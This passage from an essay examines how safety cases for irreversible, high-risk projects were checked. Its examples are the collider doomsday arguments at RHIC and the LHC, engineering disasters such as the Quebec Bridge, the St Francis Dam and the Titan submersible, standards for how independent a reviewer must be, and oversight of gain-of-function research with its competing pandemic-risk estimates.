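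The actual yield was nearly twice the top of the predicted range, because the range didn't allow for a reaction missing from the model. LA-602 had exaggerated the rate of a reaction that nobody had measured, whereas the Bravo designers in effect gave one reaction a rate of zero. That assumption is easy to make without noticing.

Scientists discovered the error in the Castle Bravo calculation when the bomb exploded. The feared outcome with particle colliders was the end of the Earth, so the only safe way to find a mistake was to check the safety argument before running them.

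### The Brookhaven collider and the cosmic-ray argument

In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory, near New York, was about to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together at almost the speed of light. *Scientific American* printed a reader's letter asking whether it might make a black hole. According to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a law article by Eric Johnson, the physicist Frank Wilczek commented on the letter and, "apparently as an afterthought", suggested that the collider might produce a strangelet. This is a hypothetical lump of matter containing strange quarks as well as the two kinds found in ordinary nuclei. A stable strangelet with a negative charge would attract and absorb nuclei, and might keep growing until it had converted the whole planet.

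Wilczek thought such a disaster "not plausible", but newspapers took up the story. At the laboratory's request, four physicists, including Jaffe, Busza and Wilczek himself, then reviewed the danger. Like Teller, Wilczek helped to answer a fear he had raised. *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* argued that a disaster would require four unlikely conditions. Strange matter would have to be stable in bulk, small lumps of it (strangelets) would have to last long enough to do harm and carry a negative charge, and the collider would have to be able to make them. The physicists thought the last condition especially doubtful, since strangelets are cold and the collisions are extremely hot. They mention a comparison with making an ice cube in a furnace.

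These arguments were theoretical, so physicists looked for evidence in cosmic rays, fast particles from space that have been colliding with matter for billions of years. If such collisions could make a dangerous strangelet, the Moon ought to have been destroyed long ago. Jaffe and colleagues estimated that iron nuclei from space had struck iron on the Moon about 10²⁸ times, mostly at lower energies than RHIC's, whereas RHIC would produce about 2 × 10¹¹ collisions in ten years.

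The Moon's survival proves less than it seems to. When a cosmic ray hits the Moon, the debris flies off at nearly the speed of light, and a strangelet moving that fast would probably break up before it stopped. In a collider, two beams meet head-on, so the debris can be almost at rest. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, therefore looked for a natural process that was more like a collider:

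1. Cosmic rays sometimes meet head-on in space with nearly equal energies. Any strangelet they made would be slow.
2. Slow strangelets would come to rest in the thin gas between the stars.
3. New stars form from this gas, so some of them would contain strangelets.
4. A strangelet would convert its star into strange matter, probably in something like a supernova explosion.
5. Astronomers see at most about five supernovae per thousand years in a typical galaxy, so strangelets can't be destroying stars more often than that.

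Dar and colleagues worked backwards from the last step and concluded that RHIC had a less than two in a billion chance per year of making a dangerous strangelet. They said it was safe to run the collider for 500 million years.

This argument also had a gap. Jaffe and colleagues noted that if strangelets decayed after a little more than a ten-millionth of a second, those made in space would vanish before a star could form around them, while one made at RHIC might still last long enough to start the disaster. If strangelets were also made only at rest, neither the Moon nor the supernovae would be evidence that RHIC was safe. Jaffe and colleagues found these assumptions far-fetched, and pointed out that even if they made the evidence inapplicable, they would not make a disaster more likely.

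Ord and colleagues count about thirty steps in the supernova argument. Even at one error per 10,000 steps, the argument would have a 0.3% chance of being flawed. That is more than a million times the published bound of two in a billion, so nobody should have taken the bound literally.

### What critics found

In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent 2003, published in *Risk Analysis* in 2004), the physicist Adrian Kent accepted the published bounds for the sake of argument and asked whether they were small enough. He multiplied them by the world's population, about six billion, to get the expected deaths. The bound from Dar and colleagues, two in 100 million over ten years, allows up to 120 expected deaths, and the most cautious of the Brookhaven bounds, one in 100,000, allows 60,000. Kent doubted that any government would have approved RHIC if it had been certain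 to kill 120 people. Comparing risks of different sizes requires some calculation of this kind, though De Rújula thought it "absurd" to multiply the bound by the global population.

Kent also showed that the claim about 500 million years was wrong. At a risk of two in a billion per year, the expected number of disasters over that time is one, so the Earth would more likely than not be destroyed.

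The Brookhaven reviewers made a similar mistake in their first version, where they described a bound of about one in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". Kent later guessed that they had been reassured by how strongly the Moon's survival rules out a near-certain disaster. If RHIC were almost certain to cause a disaster, cosmic rays would have made at least 10,000 dangerous strangelets on the Moon, and the Moon could not have survived. But if RHIC had a one in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster, cosmic rays would have made about one, and the Moon would have had a 37% chance of surviving. Its survival is therefore almost no evidence against a risk that small.

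After Kent's criticism, Jaffe and colleagues removed the reassuring words and said they would not try to decide what risk was acceptable. *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* (Kent, 2000) describes this as a considerable change of position. Jaffe and colleagues replied, in effect, that they had always relied mainly on theory. Kent allowed that this argument might be defensible, but it was not the one the public had heard.

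To judge how small the risk should have been, Kent compared it with British policy on nuclear waste, which aims to keep the risk of killing about five people below one in a million per year. Applying the same standard to everyone alive gives a limit of about one in 10¹⁵ per year, and counting future generations would make it far stricter. Kent partly agrees with the objection that this leaves out the benefits of the research. However, the benefits could only show that the risk was worth taking, not that it was negligible, as the reviewers had claimed.

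In 2005, when RHIC had been running for five years, Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out a different flaw in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* The Earth's survival is poor evidence that collisions are safe because, as with Trinity, nobody would be left to observe the other outcome.

The problem is worst for vacuum decay, a speculative disaster in which a bubble of altered space spreads at the speed of light and destroys everything it meets. Nobody could see such a bubble coming, so the lack of sightings is not evidence that vacuum decay doesn't happen. Jaffe and colleagues had put the risk at RHIC below 2 × 10⁻²⁶ for gold collisions, because countless similar collisions had already happened without destroying us.

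Tegmark and Bostrom used the date of the Earth's formation instead. If disasters strike at random every τ years on average, a region's chance of surviving for t years is e^(−t/τ). When τ is short, most observers should find themselves on planets that formed early, because few regions last long enough to produce late ones. The Earth formed about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If τ were 1.1 billion years, an observer would have only a 0.1% chance of living on a planet that formed so late, so τ is probably longer. Natural collisions should trigger disasters at least a thousand times as often as accelerators do, so Tegmark and Bostrom put the risk from accelerators below one in a trillion (10⁻¹²) per year.

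Kent (2005) found problems with the correction as well. In *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom*, he objected that the formula assumes disasters prevent planets from forming as effectively as they destroy them afterwards, when a passing strangelet can't ruin a planet that doesn't exist yet. This seems right for most of the disasters on the list, but vacuum decay, the case where the argument was needed most, would wipe out a region whether or not it had any planets. Kent's other objection is harder to answer. The factor of a thousand came from the Brookhaven report, but under that report's most cautious assumptions the factor was only ten, which would weaken the bound to one in ten billion.

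Kent also made an error, doubling one of the Brookhaven probabilities in his paper. He corrected it in 2015 after Johnson queried the number.

### Three arguments in a row

The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, was built to reach much higher energies, and the main worry was that it might create black holes. In 1999 Jaffe and colleagues had called it a "pipe dream" that accelerators might come near the energies at which quantum effects of gravity matter. Two years later, theorists were discussing how the LHC might produce microscopic black holes if space had extra dimensions that made gravity stronger at very short distances. A CERN group answered in 2003 that such black holes would evaporate at once. When critics asked how anyone could be sure, CERN physicists offered a third argument in 2008.

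*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* treats these changes in the arguments as a reason for suspicion because the conclusion stayed the same. People determined to switch on their machine might produce this pattern, but so might honest physicists who were right all along and kept improving their reasons. Asking whether the newest argument could have come out the other way helps distinguish the two.

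*Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes* (Giddings and Mangano, 2008) arranges its arguments so that each one assumes the previous one has failed.

The first is that microscopic black holes would evaporate. Stephen Hawking calculated in the 1970s that black holes give off radiation and shrink, and several later derivations agree. Nobody has observed this radiation, but there is a more general reason to expect these black holes to decay. If particles can combine to form a black hole, then under quantum mechanics it can break up into particles again. A microscopic one would do so within about 10⁻²⁷ seconds.

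If the black holes were instead stable, most would start with an electric charge, because the quarks that formed them are charged. Cosmic rays would have made the same objects, and matter slows charged objects down, so they would have stopped inside the Earth or the Sun. The survival of both is evidence that such black holes are not dangerous. This argument does not cover a black hole that loses its charge without evaporating, but physicists explain the two processes by similar principles.

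Suppose this happens anyway. A neutral black hole made by a cosmic ray would pass straight through the Earth, but a slow one from the LHC might stay. Giddings and Mangano therefore calculated how fast it could grow, which depends on the distance at which gravity returns to its ordinary strength. If this distance is below about 20 nanometres, the black hole would take longer than the Earth's remaining lifetime to become dangerous. If it is larger, the black hole could threaten the Earth sooner, but those made by cosmic rays would also have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars long ago, because these stars are dense enough to stop even fast black holes. Astronomers know of many such stars that are more than a billion years old.

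The star argument works for any distance above about 1.5 nanometres, so the two halves of the third argument overlap. Giddings and Mangano assumed the fastest possible growth in the Earth and the slowest possible growth in the stars. Their conclusion could have been different, because a lack of old white dwarfs would have left a gap in the argument. The star argument also avoids the flaw that Tegmark and Bostrom found, since we would still be here to notice if distant white dwarfs had disappeared.

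Suppose the first argument has a 1% chance of failing, and each later one has a 10% chance of failing if those before it have failed. The chance that all three fail is then one in 10,000. These numbers are only illustrative, but the layered structure is a good one because the third argument rests mostly on astronomy and on how gravity acts at a distance, and does not depend on Hawking being right. The arguments still share some assumptions. The second and third both depend on what cosmic rays do, and the same two people put all three together.

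### How strong was the evidence?

Ord and colleagues praised the paper and still thought it shouldn't be the last word. If L is the number of expected deaths that society would accept, and 6.5 billion people would die, their bound is:

P(X|not A) × P(not A) ≤ L ÷ 6.5 billion

If the safety argument has a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed, a limit of a thousand expected deaths allows a 0.15% chance of disaster given a flaw. Lowering the limit to one expected death reduces that allowed chance to about 1.5 in a million.

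The physicists' best argument for the LHC's safety is that similar collisions have long occurred in nature without apparent harm. In *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) calculated that cosmic rays have produced the equivalent of about 100,000 complete LHC programmes on the Earth, a billion on the Sun and 10³¹ in the visible universe. Each LHC collision releases about as much energy as two mosquitoes colliding, though in a far smaller space. Ellis and colleagues saw no basis for "any conceivable threat" from the collider.

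This reply bears on the quantity that Ord and colleagues found hardest to estimate. It doesn't depend on knowing how the disaster would happen, so it still has some force if the detailed theory is wrong. Speed is again its weak point, but an unknown danger would have to be harmless when fast, deadly when slow, and unable to destroy dense stars. That combination seems very unlikely, which makes the safety case for the LHC much stronger than the one Brookhaven first published. An explicit estimate of the remaining risk would have made it stronger still.

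### Who could check, and what difference it made

| Case | Who could check the reasoning | What exposed the problems | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Castle Bravo | People cleared for secret weapons work | The explosion | Nothing until people had been harmed |
| Brookhaven collider | Anyone who could follow the published papers | Outside critics, and other physicists working on the same question | The wording and the bounds |
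| Large Hadron Collider | Anyone who could follow the published papers | New theories and doubts about evaporation | A stronger argument before the machine started |

We know about the collider physicists' errors because they published their work. A secret calculation can have fewer known errors because fewer people have checked it, so the number of corrections doesn't show that the collider physicists were more careless than the weapon designers.

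The collider reviews were hardly independent. Four of the five members of the 2008 safety group worked in CERN's own theory division, including Mangano, whose black-hole paper the group relied on. According to *The Black Hole Case*, the group received that paper before the public or other scientists saw it. Publication partly made up for this. When the physicist Rainer Plaga argued in August 2008 that black holes might still be dangerous, Giddings and Mangano replied the same month in *Comments on claimed risk from metastable black holes* (2008). However, *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* notes that they did not address all of Plaga's points.

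Useful criticism also came from unexpected sources. A cosmologist and a philosopher noticed the problem with survivors, and a lawyer caught Kent's doubled figure. CERN helped to fund Kent's work, so a laboratory can evidently pay for criticism of its own staff.

But the corrections had little effect on whether the machines ran. The American government had approved RHIC based partly on the original Brookhaven review, and Kent knew of no attempt to seek approval again after the reviewers revised it. In April 2003 the laboratory's website still directed readers to the unrevised version. RHIC kept running while Tegmark, Bostrom and Kent argued about how to repair its safety case. Kent proposed first agreeing on an acceptable level of risk, then having people with no stake in the experiment examine the evidence well before the experiment was ready to start.

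## Accident inquiries into engineers who decided without a check

For more than a century, engineers have called for the kind of early outside check that Kent proposed, usually after a disaster. When a bridge or dam collapses, a government can appoint investigators who question witnesses under oath and read their letters, so we know much more about how some engineers reached their decisions than about how the physicists at Los Alamos reached theirs. Proceeding is irreversible for the people who die in a collapse, even if engineers can rebuild the bridge.

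### The Quebec Bridge, 1907

In 1903 the Quebec Bridge Company was preparing to build a bridge across the St Lawrence River with a span of 1,800 feet, longer than any then standing. Peter Szlapka, the designing engineer at the Phoenix Bridge Company of Pennsylvania, led the design. Theodore Cooper, a New York consultant with one of the best reputations in North America, checked the plans for the Quebec company. Cooper had also made the two boldest choices himself, lengthening the span from 1,600 feet and allowing higher stresses in the steel than past practice supported.

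The Royal Commission's *Quebec Bridge Inquiry Report* (1908) shows that the Canadian government nearly arranged an outside check. Its own bridge engineer, R. C. Douglas, criticised the high stresses in July 1903. Douglas's superior, Collingwood Schreiber, sided with Cooper but got permission to hire another bridge specialist to examine every detailed drawing and correct it if necessary. Cooper protested: "This puts me in the position of a subordinate, which I cannot accept." John Deans, the Phoenix company's chief engineer, also lobbied against the plan, because he wanted the government's approval to be "a mere formality". Cooper went to Ottawa, and by mid-August the government had dropped the idea. Drawings still had to go to Schreiber's department, but its officials treated Cooper's signature as practically final.

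A designer must estimate a bridge's weight before calculating how strong its parts need to be, and then correct the estimate as the drawings progress. Szlapka didn't correct his. In April 1904 he expected the bridge to weigh at most about 62.7 million pounds, but the weight calculated from the finished drawings was 73.3 million, 17% more. Although Cooper worked for a different company, his check could not have caught the error because he used Szlapka's figures. He asked Szlapka whether they were right, and then confirmed that the separate loads added up to at least the estimated total.

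Shortages of money and time made the mistake more likely. The Quebec company had so little money that its engineers did little design work between 1900 and 1903. Then everyone hurried, partly because the government wanted the bridge ready for Quebec's tercentenary in 1908, and in the rush nobody revised the estimated weight. Cooper's fee was too small to pay for a proper staff, so he did work that a junior could have done and had no time to question the data and theories behind the design.

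Cooper learned of the error in February 1906, after the builders had put part of the steel in place. He estimated that it raised the stresses by 7 to 10%, decided that the bridge could bear them and let the work go on. The Royal Commission thought this error alone was serious enough to condemn the bridge, but the main cause of the collapse was the weakness of the lower chords, the members that take the compression along the bottom of the bridge. Szlapka had designed them and Cooper had approved them. Neither man had arranged the special tests that such a new design needed.

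On 27 August 1907, inspectors found that one of these chords had bent more than an inch further in about a week. Nobody at the site was competent to judge what this meant, so they sent a young inspector, Norman McLure, to New York to ask Cooper. Cooper was nearly seventy, in poor health, and had not visited the bridge since the steelwork began to go up. On 29 August he telegraphed the Phoenix company to add no more load. Deans saw the message at about three o'clock but did little but arrange a meeting with McLure, who was on his way. At the meeting they decided to wait until morning. The bridge fell at almost that minute, killing 75 of the 86 men working on it.

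The commissioners blamed errors of judgment by Szlapka and Cooper. They did not think either man had neglected his duty, tried to save money or lacked the common knowledge of the profession. They thought Cooper had deserved everyone's confidence, although his involvement had created "a false feeling of security". They mainly advised that several engineers should examine the unproven features of any entirely new design, but admitted that the most competent engineers of the time would have endorsed giving the responsibility to the ablest man.

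Schreiber's specialist would probably have saved the bridge. The commissioners said that anyone who recalculated the weight from the drawings early in 1905 would have seen the error immediately. But the weakness of the chords was harder to detect, because engineers did not yet understand large steel columns well. After the collapse, Cooper declined to take charge of correcting the design and wrote that the job should go to "younger and abler men", according to STRUCTURE magazine.

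### The St Francis Dam, 1928

William Mulholland, the chief engineer of the Los Angeles water bureau, had built the aqueduct that supplied the city. California law did not require a reviewer for his dams, because the state supervised some dams but exempted those that cities built. He relied on his own judgment and often kept calculations and specifications in his head, according to the Los Angeles Times (1987).

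Mulholland's St Francis Dam, in a canyon north of Los Angeles, was two years old when it gave way just before midnight on 12 March 1928. He had inspected a new leak that morning and judged the dam safe. The flood ran 54 miles to the Pacific. The exact death toll is unknown. The Huntington, a library that holds a transcript of the inquest, puts it at roughly 400, and Rogers, in *The 1928 St. Francis Dam Failure*, counts more than 432.

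A month after the flood, a coroner's jury found that the rock under the dam was very poor and that the design did not suit it. The jurors held Mulholland and his bureau responsible for this engineering error but found no evidence of a crime. SCVHistory's *Verdict of Coroner's Jury* reproduces their main conclusions.

The jurors thought the city, the state and the public had made a second, "more fundamental" error by letting one official make decisions on which hundreds of lives depended. In their view, a great dam should never depend on "the sole judgment of one man", however eminent. They wanted three independent groups of experts to judge such structures, according to the last page of the verdict, which Cougar News reproduces. The disaster led California to create a state agency for dam safety and to register professional engineers.

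The jurors went too far when they added that independent checking would eliminate the effect of human error. J. David Rogers, a geological engineer, studied the collapse for 15 years and concluded that the dam's eastern edge sat on an ancient landslide. The Los Angeles Times' *Mulholland's Design Not to Blame in Dam Collapse* reports his view that Mulholland missed it because geological knowledge was limited at the time. If Rogers is correct, this was an error in theory that the whole profession shared, and an outside geologist might have approved the site too. The jury's point about public policy still stands, because nobody could have known in advance that reviewers would be unable to see the dam's worst flaw.

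### The Titan submersible, 2023

Plenty of competent people were willing to criticise the work of OceanGate, an American company that took paying passengers to the wreck of the *Titanic*. Owners of submersibles commonly have them "classed", which means that a classification society checks the design and construction against published rules. OceanGate didn't have its submersible, the *Titan*, classed or register it with any country. In a 2019 blog post the company argued that explaining each innovation to outsiders would hold it back. The most important innovation was the hull, a carbon-fibre cylinder with titanium domes at its ends, whereas deep-diving submersibles usually have a steel or titanium sphere.

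The U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of the Marine Board of Investigation* (2025) describes years of warnings. OceanGate fired its director of marine operations after he reported safety problems, and sued him when he complained to the federal workplace safety agency. The agency had a backlog and never began an investigation. The director withdrew his complaint in December 2018.

In spring 2018, more than twenty submersible professionals signed a letter urging Stockton Rush, OceanGate's chief executive, to put safety first and follow the industry's established practices. The exhibit list in the U.S. Coast Guard's *Titan Submersible* dates the letter to 27 March 2018. The organisers had sought support from the Marine Technology Society, but the society never formally sent the letter because of its own rules. Rush received a copy anyway and telephoned the person who had started the letter.

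In April 2019 the owner of another submarine went down in the *Titan* and heard noises like gunshots. He wrote to Rush that part of the hull might be breaking down, and asked what Rush's "go/no-go criteria" were. In the reply that the U.S. Coast Guard quotes, Rush said he planned up to five more dives to gather data, but named no result that would make him stop.

The one person who did stop the dives was OceanGate's own director of engineering, who refused to approve the hull for that summer's expedition. Soon afterwards a pilot found a crack in it. OceanGate told its customers that the expedition was off because of trouble with the support ship. The director later testified that his refusal had angered Rush and led to his dismissal. OceanGate built a second hull, but Rush left the director's post vacant for the 2023 season.

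On 18 June 2023 the second hull imploded at a depth of about 3,350 metres, killing Rush and the four people with him. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Submersible Implosion and Loss of Life* (2026) found that OceanGate had never confirmed that the finished carbon fibre had the properties its designers assumed. The company relied on sensors to warn the pilot in time to surface, but had not shown that they would do so reliably. According to gCaptain, a shipping news site, the US National Transportation Safety Board also blamed an inadequate engineering process. The Coast Guard considered the deaths preventable.

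The *Titan* had reached the *Titanic* several times in 2021 and 2022, but those dives did not prove that its hull was sound. Repeated success reduces doubt about a machine that stays the same from one use to the next. The Canadian board's laboratory concluded that the carbon fibre had probably accumulated damage on every dive, bringing the hull closer to failure each time. The company's own sensors recorded signs of serious structural damage in 2022, but it kept using the hull.

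OceanGate's critics were competent, and some had seen the evidence, but most had no power to stop a dive. The engineering director had that power in 2019, yet his job depended on the man he had to refuse. A group that appoints an internal checker should therefore decide in advance who can dismiss the checker, and should not give that power to the person who most wants to go ahead.

### Citicorp Center, 1978

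William LeMessurier also led a novel design, but he re-examined it himself. He was the structural engineer of Citicorp Center, a 59-storey tower in New York finished in 1977. The tower stands on four giant columns, one at the middle of each side instead of at the corners, because a church occupied one corner of the site. The journalist Joe Morgenstern told the story in *The New Yorker* in 1995, largely from LeMessurier's own account.

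LeMessurier had calculated the effect of winds that hit the tower's faces squarely, as the building code required. In June 1978, after a student asked about the columns, he calculated that winds hitting the corners would increase the force in some diagonal braces by 40%. He had also recently learned that his firm had agreed to join the braces with bolts instead of the stronger welds in his design.

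The bolts were in more danger than the braces. The building's weight presses each joint together while the wind pulls it apart, so the bolts hold only the difference. If the wind pulls with a force of 100 and the weight pushes back with 75, the bolts carry 25. If the pull rises by 40%, to 140, they carry 65, which is 160% more. LeMessurier found the same increase in the real tower. He estimated that if a power cut disabled the machinery that steadied the building, a storm strong enough to bring it down would come about once in 16 years.

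He took these results to Alan Davenport, a Canadian wind expert who had tested a model of the tower. Davenport told him the increase could be more than 40%. LeMessurier then told the architect, the insurers and the bank. Leslie Robertson, an engineer of the World Trade Center, joined the discussions as an outside expert. From August to October, welders worked at night to attach steel plates over about 200 joints.

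City officials knew of the danger and helped plan an evacuation in case of a hurricane, but the people who worked in the tower or lived nearby did not know. The bank announced that it was strengthening some joints and that there was no danger. The public learned of the danger 17 years later from Morgenstern's article.

LeMessurier let other experts examine his work even though the review might have ended his career, which Cooper had refused to do. The secrecy is much harder to defend. It may have prevented a panic, but it also kept people from deciding for themselves whether to stay near the tower in a storm.

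It also kept most engineers from checking the alarm itself. About forty years later, researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology used modern methods to analyse a tower with the same layout and found that winds on the corners were less of a threat than LeMessurier had believed. They recommended another look at whether the repair had been necessary. His alarm may therefore have contained an argument error too, this time on the side of caution. He was still right to act, even if there was a good chance that he was mistaken, because the repair cost a few million dollars and a collapse could have killed thousands of people.

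### Matching the checker to the stakes

No industry can afford to have another firm review every structure, down to garden walls. Some industries instead set in advance how independent a check must be, so that the decision to accept one isn't left to the engineer in charge, as it was with Cooper.

Britain adopted rules requiring independent checks of bridges after two collapses in 1970. Both bridges used box girders, which are long hollow beams of steel plate, and both fell during construction. The collapse at Milford Haven in Wales killed four people, and the collapse of the West Gate Bridge in Melbourne killed 35. The same British firm had designed both bridges. A government committee under Alec Merrison then called for independent checks of both the design and the method of building.

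Under the present British rules for highway structures, another engineer on the design team may check a simple structure. A more complicated one needs a check by a separate team, which can belong to the same firm. If the structure is novel or very complex, or has a span of more than 50 metres, the checkers must come from a different organisation. They are supposed to do their own analysis, which should stop them from copying a wrong estimate of the weight.

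IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic systems that keep dangerous equipment safe, has a similar scale based on what could happen if the system failed. The table shows the minimum independence required of the assessor.

| Possible consequence | Familiar, fairly simple system | Novel or complex system |
|---|---|---|
| Minor injury | Independent person | Independent person |
| One death, or serious permanent injuries | Independent person | Independent department |
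| Several deaths | Independent department | Independent organisation |
| Very many deaths | Independent organisation | Independent organisation |

A team with little experience of similar designs should also use the right-hand column. By the same logic, the *Titan*, though not an electronic system, would have needed an outside organisation to assess it, because it had a new kind of hull and carried five people.

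Neither set of rules excuses a project from the check because no suitable checker exists. IEC 61508 does let a large company use one of its own groups as the independent organisation, though, if that group has separate management and resources. A company too small to have a separate department may have to hire outsiders even for the middle grades. A dozen people who share a laboratory and a director can't divide themselves into independent organisations, so if their project could kill very many people and nobody else can assess it, they can't meet the standard. They could look for a version of the project that puts fewer people at risk, but under the standard, more work of their own can't replace the missing assessor.

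These scales have limits. The highest grade in IEC 61508 covers "very many" deaths, so an explosion at a chemical plant gets the same grade as a danger to everyone alive. A checker from a separate organisation also isn't always independent. Cooper worked for the customer, which formally made him an outside check on Szlapka, but he had chosen the span and the stresses himself and was partly reviewing his own decisions. Even an independent checker misses some errors.

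### Failures and hindsight

Inquiries start from failures, so they are poor evidence of how often unchecked engineers fail. The investigations at Quebec, at the St Francis Dam and into the *Titan* all found that an adequate outside check was missing. Suppose that checks make no difference. If nine in ten projects of this kind lacked one, three failures would all lack a check 73% of the time. If only one in ten lacked one, that would happen 0.1% of the time.

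Telling which situation is closer to the truth would require a count of the bridges and dams that were built on one person's judgment and are still standing, and none of these inquiries made one. The Royal Commission criticised the Quebec company for appointing a chief engineer, E. A. Hoare, who lacked the technical knowledge to direct all of the work. But it added that such appointments were "by no means uncommon", so many structures presumably survived them.

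Hindsight also makes warnings look clearer than they were. In the two days before the collapse at Quebec, which killed him, the resident engineer A. H. Birks insisted that the chord had been crooked before it went up. He knew that the designers had worked carefully and that the load was still far below the maximum they had planned for. The commissioners thought his confidence in the designers was neither unusual nor unreasonable.

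Witnesses change their accounts too. The day before the bridge fell, Hoare wrote to Cooper that he had asked the foreman to continue building. Four days after it fell, he wrote again that this was a misstatement and the foreman had already gone ahead without asking. The second version may be true, but Hoare had a strong reason to prefer it.

Investigators can also be wrong about the cause. The governor's panel on the St Francis Dam blamed Mulholland's design after twelve days, but Rogers disagreed after fifteen years of work. Agreement between inquiries is more reassuring, though less so if they share evidence. The U.S. Coast Guard and the National Transportation Safety Board collected evidence on the *Titan* together. The Canadian board's laboratory did its own analysis, so the board's agreement is more valuable.

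The best evidence in these inquiries is what people wrote before the accident, because hindsight can't have changed it. Cooper's 1903 letter and the submersible experts' 2018 letter show that someone proposed a feasible check and the person in charge didn't want it. The letters can't establish how often such critics are right, because nobody has counted the mistaken warnings. Governments don't hold inquiries into bridges that stayed up despite an engineer's objections.

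## Gain-of-function research: who reviewed what, and when

The 1974 pause on recombinant DNA research was the kind of early check that bridge and dam inquiries kept recommending, and it came before most of the experiments people feared had happened. According to ORF Middle East, the guidelines from the Asilomar conference influenced the rules of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, and the biosafety levels that laboratories use worldwide. The check was not fully independent, since many of the scientists at Asilomar wanted to do the research themselves.

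Later disputes have mostly been about gain-of-function research, which here means experiments expected to make a pathogen more transmissible or more harmful. Supporters hope to learn which natural viruses might start a pandemic, so that countries can prepare. Critics fear that an altered virus might escape and start one. Nobody could call back a virus once it had begun to spread widely among people, so these projects are irreversible even if an escape is unlikely.

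### The bird-flu papers

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, reported making forms of H5N1 bird flu that could spread between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 had killed more than half of its known human cases, but it rarely passed from one person to another. The NIH had partly funded the work. The US government consulted its National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity only after the teams had finished the experiments and wanted to publish, so the board could advise only on what to print.

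In December 2011 the board advised the journals to leave out the details that would let somebody repeat the work. In March 2012 it reviewed revised papers and voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's. The new versions explained the risks and benefits more clearly, which may have justified the reversal. But Michael Osterholm, one of the six who voted no, complained in a letter that officials had arranged the meeting to produce that result.

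Meanwhile, the researchers had announced a voluntary 60-day halt to their work in January 2012, and it lasted a year. Yandell reports in *Regulating Dangerous Research* that the government published new rules for such research in February 2013, the month after the halt ended. The halt therefore gave other groups some protection against acting too soon, but it came too late to affect the two experiments that had prompted it.

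A series of accidents at government laboratories, involving anthrax, flu and forgotten vials of smallpox, led the White House in October 2014 to pause new federal funding for gain-of-function research on flu and on the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS. The pause lasted until December 2017, when a new review framework replaced it.

### Three projects in about five years

The 2017 framework required a panel at the US health department to review a project before the department funded it if the project might reasonably be expected to create or use a pathogen with an enhanced ability to cause a pandemic. By early 2023 the panel had reviewed three such projects.

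The review came before the experiments, but the panel belonged to the department that wanted to fund the work, and the department did not publish the panel's reasoning. The public learned from a magazine in 2019 that the panel had approved two flu projects that continued Kawaoka's and Fouchier's work.

The panel saw so few projects partly because it saw only what the funding agency sent it. In 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that the health department had not made clear what "reasonably anticipated" meant. Two disputed pieces of work never reached the panel:

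- The NIH funded experiments on bat coronaviruses at the Wuhan Institute of Virology through an American charity, EcoHealth Alliance. NIH officials decided that the framework did not apply, because nobody had shown that these bat viruses could infect people.
- In 2022 Boston University researchers altered the virus that causes COVID-19. The NIH said they should have consulted it first. The university replied that its own safety committee had approved the work and that it had used its own money.

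The NIH may have applied its definition correctly to the bat viruses, which were only distant relatives of the COVID-19 virus. But often nobody knows whether an experiment will make a virus more dangerous to people until someone has done it. If review begins only after an official recognises the danger, experiments whose dangers officials fail to recognise will not be reviewed.

### Two estimates, millions of times apart

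During the funding pause, the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity expert Thomas Inglesby estimated the risk in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (2014). They began with American laboratories at the second-highest biosafety level, which had recorded four staff infections in about 2,044 laboratory-years, or 0.2% per laboratory per year. They put the chance that one infected worker would start a widespread outbreak at between 5% and 60%. Multiplying the two figures gives a roughly 0.01% to 0.1% chance per year that a laboratory working on a potential pandemic flu virus will start a pandemic. They thought such a pandemic could kill between 2 million and 1.4 billion people.

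Fouchier replied in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (2015) that these records did not describe his laboratory. None of the recorded infections had involved a virus. His building had stronger containment than the standard, and his staff had flu vaccinations and would receive drugs and go into isolation after an accident. Allowing for all this, he calculated that his work would start a pandemic less than once in 33 billion years. Lipsitch and Inglesby's figures amount to once in 1,000 to 10,000 years, so the estimates differ by a factor of 3 million to 33 million.

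Most of this gap comes from assumptions about whether a careful laboratory should count as typical of its class, and about how much each extra safeguard reduces the risk when the others are already in place. Little of it comes from the scarcity of data. With four infections, chance alone would probably not make the measured rate wrong by more than a factor of four.

Suppose a laboratory has five safeguards and each fails 1% of the time. If the failures are independent, all five fail once in 10 billion times. But a worker who doesn't notice a torn glove won't report it, take the drugs or go into isolation. If three of the safeguards always fail together like this, all five fail once in a million times, which is 10,000 times as often. Shared flaws like these are a good reason to distrust any estimate that comes from multiplying many small numbers.

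Fouchier was right that a rate based on other pathogens in other laboratories may be too high for his, and a virus that spreads among ferrets may not spread among people. But even if his laboratory were a hundred times safer than average, Lipsitch and Inglesby's lower figure would fall only to one in a million per year, which is still more than 30,000 times Fouchier's own estimate.

A decision maker can use both estimates without settling who was right. The table shows how the combined risk depends on how much one trusts Fouchier's figure and the *lower* end of Lipsitch and Inglesby's range, on the assumption that one of the two is correct.

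| Chance that Lipsitch and Inglesby's lower figure is right | Combined chance of a pandemic per laboratory-year | Expected deaths per laboratory-year |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 in 33 billion | Fewer than 0.05 |
| 0.1% | 1 in 10 million | 0.2 to 140 |
| 1% | 1 in a million | 2 to 1,400 |
| 10% | 1 in 100,000 | 20 to 14,000 |
| 100% | 1 in 10,000 | 200 to 140,000 |

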